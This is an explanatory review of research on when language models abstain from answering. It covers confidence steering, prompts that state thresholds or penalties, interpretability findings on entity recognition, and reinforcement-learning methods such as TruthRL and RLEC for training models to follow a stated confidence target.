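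Steering Gemma towards low confidence mostly made it answer less often, with only a modest gain in reliability. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence, compared with about 28% without steering. Selective accuracy fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme. These figures imply that Gemma answered an extra 59.5% of questions at the high-confidence extreme and got about half of them right. Gemma's token confidence was a weak guide to correctness in any case, with an AUROC of .63.

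The researchers then asked whether steering worked by changing Gemma's confidence or by changing the rule that turns confidence into a decision. They used a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of an intervention among the intermediate quantities it passes through. They defined two such quantities:

confidence shift = change in the probability of the best answer − change in the probability of abstaining

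rule shift = change in the chance of abstaining at a given confidence

The rule shift is the difference between two fitted curves relating confidence to abstention, one with steering and one without, taken at each question's confidence.

Each unit of steering towards high confidence raised the confidence shift by .107, and each unit of confidence shift lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. Multiplying these gives an effect of −.55 through confidence, or 67% of the total effect of −.82. The same calculation for the rule shift gives −.22, or 26%. A further −.32 passed through neither confidence nor the rule shift. The three parts add up to more than the total because the logistic curve isn't a straight line, so the percentages can't be read as shares of the total.

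Kumaran and colleagues conclude that steering mainly changed confidence and left the decision rule largely unchanged. But their measure of confidence includes the probability of the abstain option. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained whenever the abstain option was more probable than the most probable answer. The confidence shift measures the change in the gap between these two probabilities, and almost anything that makes Gemma abstain more has to change that gap.

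In the example where the model names Australia's capital, boosting only the start of "I don't know" would count as a confidence shift of about −.8, even though the balance between "Canberra" and "Sydney" would not change. The mediation analysis would then attribute much of the effect to confidence when only the inclination to abstain had changed.

The steering direction has the same weakness. The abstain option had an average probability of .12 in the high-confidence group and .27 in the low-confidence group, so the direction reflects a difference in willingness to abstain as well as in confidence in the answers. The third phase shows that a direction in Gemma's activations strongly controls abstention, but not whether that direction represents confidence, willingness to abstain, or both.

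### Stated thresholds from 0 to 100

In the fourth phase, the researchers gave the models an explicit rule in the prompt. The models were to judge privately, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely their answer was to be right. If their estimate was above a threshold T, they should give the answer. Otherwise, they should choose a fifth option, which now meant asking another model for advice. The researchers set T to 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and asked about 1,000 questions at each level.

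Their fitted rule gives the chance that a model abstains at a stated threshold T:

P(abstain) = σ((T − T₅₀) / s), where T₅₀ = a × confidence + b

T₅₀ is the indifference threshold, the stated threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. The weight a determines how much T₅₀ rises with confidence, b shifts it up or down, and s measures how gradually the model switches from answering to abstaining around it. A model that followed the stated threshold perfectly and had calibrated confidence would have a = 1, b = 0 and s close to 0. The full rule also includes a term for question difficulty, but this term made little difference in GPT-4o.

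For GPT-4o, the fit gave a = 1.80, b = −97.6 and s = 31. At a calibrated confidence of 80%, the indifference threshold is 1.80 × 80 − 97.6, or about 46%. If the prompt tells GPT-4o to answer when it is more than 50% confident, it will therefore withhold slightly more than half of the answers with 80% calibrated confidence.

The formula can also be turned around to give the confidence at which GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain:

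confidence needed = (T + 97.6) / 1.80

At a stated threshold of 50%, GPT-4o's effective threshold is 82% confidence, and at a stated threshold of 75%, it is 96%. Raising the stated threshold by 10 points raises the effective one by only 5.6 points. Even at a stated threshold of 0%, when GPT-4o should answer everything, the rule predicts that it will withhold more than half of the answers in which its confidence is below 54%.

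The large value of s makes the switch from answering to abstaining even less sharp. At 80% confidence, the predicted chance of abstaining rises from 24% when the stated threshold is 10% to 80% when it is 90%. A model that followed the threshold exactly would switch from never abstaining to always abstaining as the threshold passed 80%. Selective accuracy still improved by about 1.1 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the stated threshold.

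The other models had different weights. Their published indifference thresholds leave out the difficulty term, so they apply to a question that GPT-4o never got right in 20 attempts. The table also gives values for a question of average difficulty, which GPT-4o got right about 65% of the time.

| Model | Weight a | Shift b | Softness s | Indifference threshold at 80% confidence, hardest questions | Indifference threshold at 80% confidence, average question | Rise in confidence needed per 10 points of stated threshold |
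|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 31.0 | 46% | Little changed | 5.6 points |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 29.3 | 67% | 70% | 6.7 points |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 39.3 | 76% | 96% | 9.5 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 16.6 | 54% | 62% | 15.2 points |

Kumaran and colleagues describe DeepSeek as close to ideal because its weight is near 1 and its shift is small, but it looks less ideal once the difficulty term is included. When DeepSeek is 80% confident on a question of average difficulty, the stated threshold must reach 96% before it is as likely to abstain as to answer. It also has the softest boundary of the four. At 80% confidence, its predicted chance of abstaining rises from 10% at a stated threshold of 10% to only 52% at a threshold of 100%.

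Gemma's result depends on the choice of prompt. Under the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no reliable effect overall. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the stated threshold was 100%, and the researchers used the one that produced 100% abstention at that level. They chose it only for its result at 100%, so the gradual rise in abstention at lower thresholds is still informative. But Gemma followed some of the other prompts much less closely, even though they asked for the same thing in different words, so a user who writes a single instruction can't assume that the model will respond to its meaning.

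### Does the instruction leave confidence alone?

Kumaran and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that a model first forms a confidence signal and then compares it with a threshold. On this account, a stated threshold mainly affects the comparison and leaves the confidence signal essentially unchanged. A user who writes "be accurate" might hope for the same effect.

Their main evidence comes from analyzing GPT-4o's fourth-phase results with two measures of its confidence. When confidence was measured in the first phase, abstention correlated −.69 with confidence and .63 with the stated threshold, as if the two were separate inputs to the decision. When confidence was measured under the threshold instruction, the correlations were −.91 and .11. The researchers conclude that the instruction had already affected the second measure, which therefore reflected the decision rather than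 the belief behind it, so they relied on the first.

But confidence from the first phase can't show whether the instruction changed confidence, because the researchers recorded it before giving the instruction. If a high stated threshold lowered GPT-4o's confidence in every answer by the same amount, the earlier measurements would still rank the questions in the same order and predict abstention just as well. The later measurements fall automatically when the abstain option becomes more probable, so they can drop even if the model's confidence in its answers hasn't changed.

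One way around this is to leave out the abstain option and rescale the probabilities of the four real answers so that they add up to 1. Kumaran and colleagues did this for the second phase and found that the answers' relative probabilities had changed from the first phase, especially on questions where the model abstained. The most probable answer in the first phase was still the most probable on 92% of the questions DeepSeek answered, but on only 67% of those where it abstained. The figures were 90% and 77% for Qwen, and 78% and 67% for Gemma.

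The researchers suggest that models reassess the options when their confidence is low. A simpler explanation is that the leading options are nearly tied on low-confidence questions, so any change to the prompt can reorder them. Either way, changing the prompt altered both which answers the model preferred and how readily it abstained. The two-stage account summarises the behaviour well, but the study doesn't show that the two stages are separate inside the network or that an instruction can change one without the other.

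### What the confidence measures miss

The researchers also looked for the basis of the decision in Gemma's activations. They used activations from the first phase, when Gemma could not abstain, and took them at the colon just before its answer, after the network had processed the question and all four options. At layer 37, a linear probe on these activations explained 58% of the variation in calibrated token confidence and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. Adding one measure of confidence to the activations barely improved predictions of the other. Each measure therefore seems to capture only part of a richer internal state.

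That state contained more information about whether Gemma would later abstain than token confidence and stated confidence did. Token confidence predicted abstention in the second phase with an AUROC of .68, stated confidence with .64, and the two together with .72. After the researchers removed everything these two measures could explain, the activations still predicted abstention with an AUROC of .77. Accounting for the probabilities of all four options reduced this only to .75.

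This additional information wasn't hidden knowledge of which answers were right. A probe for correctness at the same token reached an AUROC of only .59, and the part of its output that the confidence measures didn't explain predicted abstention no better than chance. Kumaran found a similar pattern in Gemma 3. Just after the model had answered, a probe predicted its later decision with an AUROC of .95, compared with .65 for three confidence measures combined.

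Gemma's abstention therefore depends heavily on something that neither measure of confidence captures and that doesn't help to identify wrong answers. Kumaran and colleagues don't know what it is. A little of it was already present at the end of the question, before the options appeared. Activations there predicted abstention with an AUROC of .62 after the same correction for confidence. By then, the network's activations can already distinguish familiar people and things in the question from unfamiliar ones.

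### A default to decline

Research on open questions, which come without a list of options, suggests that recognition influences whether a model answers. The evidence comes from features, which are directions in the model's activations that respond to an identifiable concept, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. Researchers find features by training a second network to rebuild the model's activations from a small number of these directions.

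Researchers at Anthropic traced how features inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced the first word of its replies. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of such a person. Features associated with being unable to answer promoted this reply. They seem to be on by default, since they received input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names further strengthened these "can't answer" features.

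When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* summarises the finding as the model refusing by default unless features for known entities suppress the refusal.

To test this account, the researchers boosted the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport. When they weakened those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes responded with words that suggested uncertainty. But boosting the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to change the features by much more than their normal levels of activity to affect the model's behaviour, so these features are probably only part of the mechanism.

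*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found features that indicate whether a model recognises an athlete, a film or another named entity. Steering a chat model with these features could make it refuse questions about familiar entities or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The features came from the base model, which had been trained only to predict text, yet they also affected refusals in the chat version. Chat training therefore seems to have connected refusal to a recognition signal that already existed in the base model.

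Steering these features also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about a named thing to the end of the prompt. Changing the recognition signal can thus affect both whether the model answers and which facts reach the answer. In the terms used for "be accurate", such a change could alter both forced accuracy and the threshold.

### A threshold on familiarity

The default to decline works somewhat like a threshold, since the model answers when recognition is strong enough to overcome it. But a model can recognise a name and still lack the answer to a question about it. This led to an error when the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked the same about the less famous Josh Batson, it replied that it could not confidently name one.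 Several known-answer and known-entity features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline.

A model can also recognize a famous entity and still be wrong about it. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that, in Arabic, the model confidently associates the Eiffel Tower with Dubai instead of Paris. Steering along the entity features still worked here, even though the knowledge they gave access to was wrong.

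An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for an instruction to be accurate. Suppose the default to decline has a strength of 1, and recognition has a strength of 3 for Jordan, 1.5 for Karpathy and 0.2 for Batson. The model declines only the question about Batson. If an instruction raised the default to 2, the model would also decline to name a paper by Karpathy, which would prevent the error. But it would also decline questions about Karpathy's field or employer, even if it knew the answers, and it would still answer every question about Jordan, including obscure ones it was likely to get wrong. A higher threshold on familiarity would make the model more cautious about less famous subjects but would have little effect on its errors about famous ones.

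A better signal would help only if the decision to abstain depended on it. *Abstention geometry: knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that Llama 3.1 8B clearly represents whether a question has an answer, but that this representation is separate from its tendency to abstain. The model can therefore answer a question that it represents as unanswerable.

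## Stating a confidence level or a penalty in the prompt

A prompt can state a confidence threshold explicitly. This is an easier test for a model than "be accurate" because the prompt specifies how much caution the user wants. It also lets the experimenter work out which questions the model should decline, given its confidence in each answer.

### From a penalty to a threshold

Kalai and colleagues proposed adding the exam scoring rule described earlier to standard benchmark questions. Each prompt would state the penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t) points, and tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. They call t an explicit confidence target.

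This penalty makes the target the break-even point. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores zero, and 1 − t is positive, so answering pays exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 75% gives a penalty of .75/.25 = 3, and a target of 90% gives a penalty of .9/.1 = 9. An answer with 80% confidence has an expected score of .8 − .2 × 3 = .2 under the first rule and .8 − .2 × 9 = −1 under the second. In the other direction, a penalty of L implies a threshold of L/(1 + L). (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.)

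In the earlier example of ten questions, a model that answers the four where its confidence is at least .8 expects 3.5 right answers and 0.5 wrong ones. Its expected score is 2 points with a penalty of 3, but −1 point with a penalty of 9. With the higher penalty, the model should answer only the question where its confidence is .95, for an expected 0.5 points, because it would only break even on the one at .9. If it answered all ten, it would expect −5.2 points with the lower penalty and −28 with the higher one.

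The same researchers use a different version in their 2026 article in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns t. Answering has an expected score of p and abstaining has a guaranteed score of t, so the threshold is the same, but the model doesn't have to calculate it from a penalty. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns this version into the original one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses a third scale, on which a right answer at a threshold of 85% earns .15 and a mistake loses .85. It points out that such a rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its chance of being right.

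Kalai and colleagues want models to show "behavioural calibration", which means answering when the chance of being right is above the stated target and abstaining otherwise, whatever the target is. (Their definition accidentally reverses the condition for abstaining.) An auditor can test for this by comparing a model's right and wrong answers at different targets, so the model never has to report a number.

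Such an audit has to measure coverage as well as accuracy. Suppose the model in the example answered only the question it was most confident about at every target. Its expected accuracy of 95% would satisfy targets of 50%, 75% and 90%, but the target would have no effect on which questions it answered, and it would withhold many answers the user wanted.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that without a stated target, a cautious model and a bold one can each be better under some penalty, so no single model is best unless it is always right. With a stated target, one model could in principle be best for every user. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses the same penalty formula as a training reward, but the experiments below gave models the rule without training them on it.

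### When the prompt states a percentage

The newest test, by Moon in November 2026, used small open models and the wording of the *Nature* article. The prompt stated the target percentage and specified that abstaining would earn that percentage of the score for a right answer.

When Moon added a line limiting replies to an answer or "I abstain", the models abstained so often that a stricter target had little room to raise abstention further. Without that line, a stricter target still didn't increase abstention, which averaged 24% of questions at a target of 50%, 20% at 75% and 19% at 90%.

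The models were also sometimes inconsistent on individual questions. A model that follows the rule and has a fixed confidence in each answer can't decline a question at a target of 50% and then answer it at 90%. Across five targets from 50% to 99%, the models made such reversals on 13.5% of questions on average, and one model did so on 40%. Moon notes that the stated target might change a model's confidence, in which case some reversals could be consistent with the rule.

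The prompt's wording affected abstention more than the target percentage did. At a target of 75%, the model abstained 24% of the time when the prompt expressed the rule as a penalty, and 35% when it told the model to reply "I don't know" and listed the points for each outcome. The model abstained 10% of the time when the prompt told it to answer if it was more than 75% sure and otherwise abstain. When the prompt gave no percentage and just allowed the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, it abstained 55% of the time.

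The models might not have followed the target because they didn't know how likely they were to be right, so Moon also gave them the probability. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the chance that the answer was right, gave the rule and asked whether to answer or abstain. If the stated chance was 80%, the model should answer at a target of 50% and abstain at 90%. The small models averaged .04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the target) to 1 (following it exactly).

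Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better on this test, scoring .46 and .31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the target from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points. A model can therefore compare two numbers in its prompt to some extent without applying a threshold to its own confidence.

The *Nature* article reports better results for four much stronger models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026 the researchers tested them on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with targets of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The models abstained more as the target rose. Stating the rule also improved their scores at a target of 50%, where each wrong answer cancels a right one:

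| Model | Score with no stated rule | Score with the rule in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | .43 | .46 |
| GPT-5 | .05 | .18 |
| Grok 4 | .02 | .22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | .07 | .14 |

At 75% and 90%, however, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. The scoring formula shows what a negative score means:

score = coverage × (selective accuracy − t)/(1 − t)

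The score is negative only if selective accuracy is below t, so with a target of 90%, fewer than 90% of the answers each model gave were right. The models responded to the target, but not strongly enough to reach it.

The article also reports a result for a target of zero. With no stated rule, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and left 63.2% unanswered. When the prompt told it never to abstain, unanswered questions fell to 1.5%, right answers rose to 21.8%, and wrong answers rose to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without the instruction. The model had evidently been withholding answers selectively, and one sentence was enough to stop it. However, an instruction never to abstain is much simpler than one to abstain below 90% confidence, because the model can follow it without estimating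 its confidence.

### When the prompt states only a penalty

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models with an evaluation they call RiskEval. They told each model that a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, and "ABSTAIN" scored zero, and they also asked for its confidence. The penalties ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, which implies confidence thresholds for answering from 9% to 99%, but the prompt never stated these thresholds.

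The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, very hard questions from many fields). On all three, the models' abstention rates and stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose. GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence on HLE, for example, was 69% over all penalties and 67% over penalties of at least 10. However, the researchers used only 128 questions from HLE and GSM8K at each penalty, so they could have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

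They also checked whether each decision was consistent with the model's own stated confidence, meaning that the model answered when its confidence was at least L/(1 + L) and abstained otherwise. At penalties (L) of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's decisions on HLE were consistent only 26% of the time. A penalty of 10 requires 91% confidence, and the model's confidence averaged 67%, but it often answered anyway.

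Consistency can be a misleading measure of good judgement, because a model that always claims 100% confidence and always answers is perfectly consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest consistency in this test, 62%, largely because its stated confidence was so high, averaging 85%. Its calibration error was 73 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then calculated the threshold from the penalty and withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below it, instead of letting the models decide whether to answer. They divided each score by 1 + L to make scores comparable across penalties. On HLE, at penalties of 10 or more, this rule raised GPT-5-mini's score from −.54 to −.09 and improved every other model's score too.

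All ten scores were still negative, though, and a rule that withheld every answer would have scored zero. On GPQA, the external rule raised GPT-5-mini's score at high penalties from −.18 to +.01, also close to the zero it would get for never answering. The improvement shows that the models should have abstained far more often when penalties were high. It is much weaker evidence that their stated confidence could identify the answers worth keeping.

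Moon's external rule gives clearer evidence on that point. It used the model's P(True) for its own answer, rescaled to match accuracy on questions with known answers. At targets of 50%, 75% and 90%, it gave 46%, 17% and 4% of the answers, of which 71%, 82% and 89% were right. The same models had failed to respond to those targets in their prompts. But the rescaling doesn't always work on new questions. When Moon fitted it on one trivia set and applied it to another at a target of 75%, the rule scored worse than abstaining on every question.

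Wang and colleagues also added an instruction telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer, and to abstain if they were not confident enough. Abstention and consistency barely changed. The researchers take this as evidence of a deep habit of answering that prompting can't easily override. A simpler reason may be that both versions of the prompt also told the model to "provide your best answer". A model that doesn't work out the threshold also still has to guess how much confidence is enough.

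### Splitting the decision into steps

An earlier study, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025), examined whether this calculation was the obstacle. It gave six models multiple-choice questions along with the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. Two high-risk scoring rules gave one point for a right answer and deducted four or eight for a wrong one, so the thresholds were 80% and 89%. The two low-risk rules gave four or eight points for a right answer and deducted one for a wrong one, so the thresholds were 20% and 11%. Even a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model should never refuse under the low-risk rules.

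Stating the points had little effect. On GPQA, when each error lost eight points, it raised the average score from −3.66 to −3.47 per question. Under the low-risk rules, it slightly lowered the average score because the models refused some questions they should have guessed on. In an extreme version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always the best choice, yet the models refused only 6 to 42% of questions.

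Wu and colleagues then replaced the questions with a simple gamble, in which the models decided whether to pick one of four boxes at random under the same scoring rules. This time they refused 93 to 99% of the time in the extreme version and nearly always under the high-risk rules. So the models could usually weigh a penalty against a chance of success when they didn't also have to answer a question and judge their own answer.

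This suggested splitting the task into three separate calls, in which a model answered the question, estimated its confidence, and then decided whether to submit the answer. When each error lost eight points, this raised the average GPQA score to −1.31. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt did not consistently help. The models explicitly calculated the expected score far more often when they made the decision in a separate call.

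In one sampled reply without the calculation, the model was 95% confident and stood to gain one point or lose eight. It should have answered, because the expected gain was .95 − .05 × 8 = .55 points, but it reasoned that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain.

At least in the stronger models, part of the improvement came from choosing better which questions to answer. GPT-4o's score on medical exam questions rose from .16 to .48 under the harshest scoring rule, and more refusals alone couldn't have achieved that, since refusing everything scores zero. But separate calls also made models somewhat more reluctant in general, so they refused more often when they should have answered. On GPQA, where a right answer earned four points and an error lost one, the average score fell from .35 when the prompt didn't mention the points to .30 with separate calls.

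GPT-4o's results also show how much the score depends on the confidence estimates. With separate calls on GPQA, it scored −1.12 when the penalty for an error was four points but −0.05 when it was eight, close to the score for refusing every question. This could happen if most of its confidence estimates were between 80% and 89%, because a small rise in the threshold would then exclude nearly all of its answers.

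The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 still did much better with separate calls. Under the harshest rule, their GPQA scores rose from −1.74 to −0.52 and from −1.41 to −0.23. These models could calculate the threshold in their written reasoning, but they still didn't use it well.

### Why the experiments disagree

These results look worse than those of Kumaran and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o and three other models abstained more as the percentage in the prompt rose, but the studies differ in several ways.

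| Study | What the prompt stated | Type of question | Effect of a stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | A percentage | Multiple choice, with abstaining as a fifth option | More abstention in all four models, in one of them only with a selected prompt |
| *Nature* article | A percentage and a matching reward for abstaining | Short open answers | More abstention in all four models, but not enough |
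| Moon | The same | Short open answers | Slightly less abstention on average |
| Wang and colleagues | A penalty | Open answers and multiple choice | Almost none |
| Wu and colleagues | Points for each outcome | Multiple choice, with an option to refuse | Too little refusal when errors were costly |

Moon and the *Nature* researchers used the same wording and the same kind of question, and Moon's models also failed to abstain more at 90% than at 75% on a version of SimpleQA, so the different outcomes must come largely from the models. The four in the *Nature* study were far more capable and reasoned before answering, but we can't tell from this comparison whether capability, reasoning or some other aspect of their training made the difference.

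Two studies, one by Kumaran and colleagues and one by Wu and colleagues, tested GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. In the first, the model abstained on 47% of questions even when the stated confidence threshold was only 10%, and more often at higher thresholds. In the second, telling the model it would lose eight points for an error raised its GPQA score by only 0.13 points per question, about what it would have gained by refusing 4% of questions at random.

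The need to turn the penalty into a threshold probably explains part of this contrast, since models did much better when given the gamble by itself. But the prompts also differed in other ways. Kumaran and colleagues asked for a single digit with no written reasoning, and models abstained by asking another model for advice. Wu and colleagues asked for reasoning first and called abstaining a refusal. Models may pass a question on more readily than they refuse it, or may be more inclined to answer once they have written an argument for one of the options.

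The missing calculation can't fully explain the RiskEval results either. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 10 points moves the threshold from 9% to 91%, so a model with only a rough sense that larger penalties call for more caution should have abstained more, even without calculating either threshold. Abstention might not change much between 10 and 100 points, because the threshold only rises from 91% to 99%.

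A penalty doesn't always work worse than a percentage. The *Nature* researchers ran a small check with penalties in place of rewards for abstaining and found similar performance. In Moon's experiment, the penalty wording produced slightly more abstention than the original. But both of Moon's wordings also stated the percentage, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a model has to derive it from the penalty. A cleaner test would give the same models the same questions, once with only a penalty and once with only the equivalent percentage.

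Abstaining is easy in multiple choice because it is one of the listed options. With open questions, the model has to begin a different kind of reply, and Moon's results show that how often it does so depends strongly on whether the prompt supplies the words. But format alone doesn't determine whether the instruction works. In the *Nature* study, stating a percentage worked to some extent on open questions, while Wu and colleagues found that stating points hardly worked on multiple-choice questions.

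Some of the disagreement also comes from how researchers chose their prompts and models. Kumaran and colleagues picked a prompt that worked for Gemma and excluded a model that seldom abstained, so their result is evidence of what a model can do with suitable wording. Wang and colleagues gave every model the same unadjusted prompt, which is closer to what a user can expect from a first attempt. Wu and colleagues averaged over three phrasings.

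A model may follow a threshold exactly and still answer nearly everything because it is too confident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol reported 90 to 100% confidence in almost all its answers, while Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the scale. If GPT-5.6-sol compared those figures with a target of 75%, it would still answer almost every question. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 frontier models and found that the newer ones did not always have better-calibrated stated confidence, so this problem may not disappear as models improve. Neither study tested whether the models would obey a stated threshold.

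But overconfidence does not explain GPT-5-mini's behaviour in RiskEval. Its average stated confidence on HLE was well below the level needed to justify answering under the high penalties, yet most of its decisions still went against the scoring rule.

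## Training a model to obey a stated threshold

The models in the prompting experiments had not been trained specifically to follow a confidence threshold, and most followed it weakly or not at all. Reinforcement learning can train a model to do this. The model writes several responses to a question, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training updates the model's weights to make the higher-reward responses more likely. If the rule penalises wrong answers but not abstentions, the model can learn to abstain when it would probably be wrong.

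### One penalty, one threshold

The simplest version uses the same penalty throughout training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a right answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% confident. It trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions that came with retrieved documents. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% of questions, while abstentions rose from 7.7% to 24.0% and right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. When abstentions also scored −1, the model got 60.3% right but almost never abstained.

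They also varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns r points, answering has the higher expected reward only when 2p − 1 is greater than r, where p is the chance of being right. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 therefore imply thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. The three models abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions, and answered 68%, 74% and 76% of the rest correctly.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, changed the penalty for errors instead. They trained five copies of Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics:

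| Penalty for an error | Implied threshold | Abstention | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

A large penalty can also make a model abstain too often. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle.

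These methods build one threshold into each model's weights, so a user who wants a different threshold needs a different model. To make the threshold adjustable, training has to link it to something in the prompt.

### The first attempt

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a method they called Explicit Risk Thresholding to try to train a model to obey a stated threshold. For each training question, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1. They included t and the matching penalty, t/(1 − t), in the prompt and rewarded the model by the same rule.

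The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way on mathematics problems, and it abstained about equally often at every target. It declined questions even at a target of zero, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, and often got fewer right than a model trained only to be correct. They thought this happened because the random targets made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

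In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, Zefeng He and colleagues reproduced the failure and traced it to one step in the training algorithm.

### How the penalty cancels out

The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same prompt and judges each one against the rest of the group. It turns a response's reward into an "advantage":

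advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The division keeps updates at a similar scale whether a question's rewards are close together or far apart.

Suppose a group contains only two reward values, a higher one H and a lower one L, and a fraction f of the responses earn H. Then:

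mean = fH + (1 − f)L

standard deviation = (H − L) √(f(1 − f))

A response that earns H is (1 − f)(H − L) above the mean, and one that earns L is f(H − L) below it. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels H − L in both cases:

advantage of H = √((1 − f)/f)

advantage of L = −√(f/(1 − f))

Neither advantage depends on the rewards themselves, only on how many responses earned each. Take a group of eight in which seven responses abstain and one gives a wrong answer:

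| | Target 50%, penalty 1 | Target 90%, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean | −0.125 | −1.125 |
| Standard deviation | 0.331 | 2.976 |
| Wrong answer, before division | −0.875 | −7.875 |
| Wrong answer, after division | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| Abstention, before division | +0.125 | +1.125 |
| Abstention, after division | +0.38 | +0.38 |

The penalty is nine times as large at the higher target, but after division the wrong answer counts against the model by the same amount.

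The size of the penalty matters because the same question can produce both right and wrong answers. Suppose the model's answer is right 70% of the time, so it should answer at a target of 50% and abstain at 90%. If the one answer in the group is right, its advantage is +0.875 before division and +2.65 after, at either target. With division, the average push towards answering is .7 × 2.65 − .3 × 2.65, or about +1.06, at both targets. Without division, the average is .7 × .875 − .3 × .875 = +0.35 at the lower target and .7 × .875 − .3 × 7.875 = −1.75 at the higher one. In groups like this one, division makes the model learn as if the target were always 50%. This does no harm in TruthRL's standard setup, where the threshold is 50%.

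A group that contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keeps some information about the penalty, because dividing by one number can't equalise the gaps between three rewards. This may be why TruthRL's three abstention rewards produced different amounts of abstention even though its training used division. But in the runs that Zefeng He and colleagues examined, such groups were rare and became rarer. Groups in which every response earned the same reward became the most common, and they don't change the model because every advantage is zero.

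### Keeping the penalty under control

The obvious remedy, subtracting the group mean without the division, could make training unstable. The penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, and at 99% it is 99 points, so a few questions with high targets could dominate an update.

The researchers therefore multiplied all three rewards by (1 − t)^b, where b controls how strongly the rewards shrink at high targets:

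right answer: (1 − t)^b

wrong answer: −t(1 − t)^(b − 1)

abstention: 0

At a target of 90%, setting b to 0 gives the original rewards of 1 and −9, while setting it to 1 gives 0.1 and −0.9. The expected reward for answering is (1 − t)^(b − 1) × (p − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so b doesn't change the break-even point. A smaller b gives a stronger signal about the target but makes training less steady, so the researchers raised b gradually from 0 to 1. They call the whole method RLEC, for Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets.

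Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 reading questions. Some of the reading questions lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. The confidence target, t, ranged from 0 to 90%. The prompt told the model to work step by step, assess its confidence honestly and answer only if it was at least t confident ("otherwise do not guess"). The prompt didn't mention points or penalties, so the model encountered them only through the rewards.

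### A model that follows the number

As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the trained model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% across eight test sets. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with Explicit Risk Thresholding, with TruthRL's fixed penalty, or only to be correct behaved almost the same at every target.

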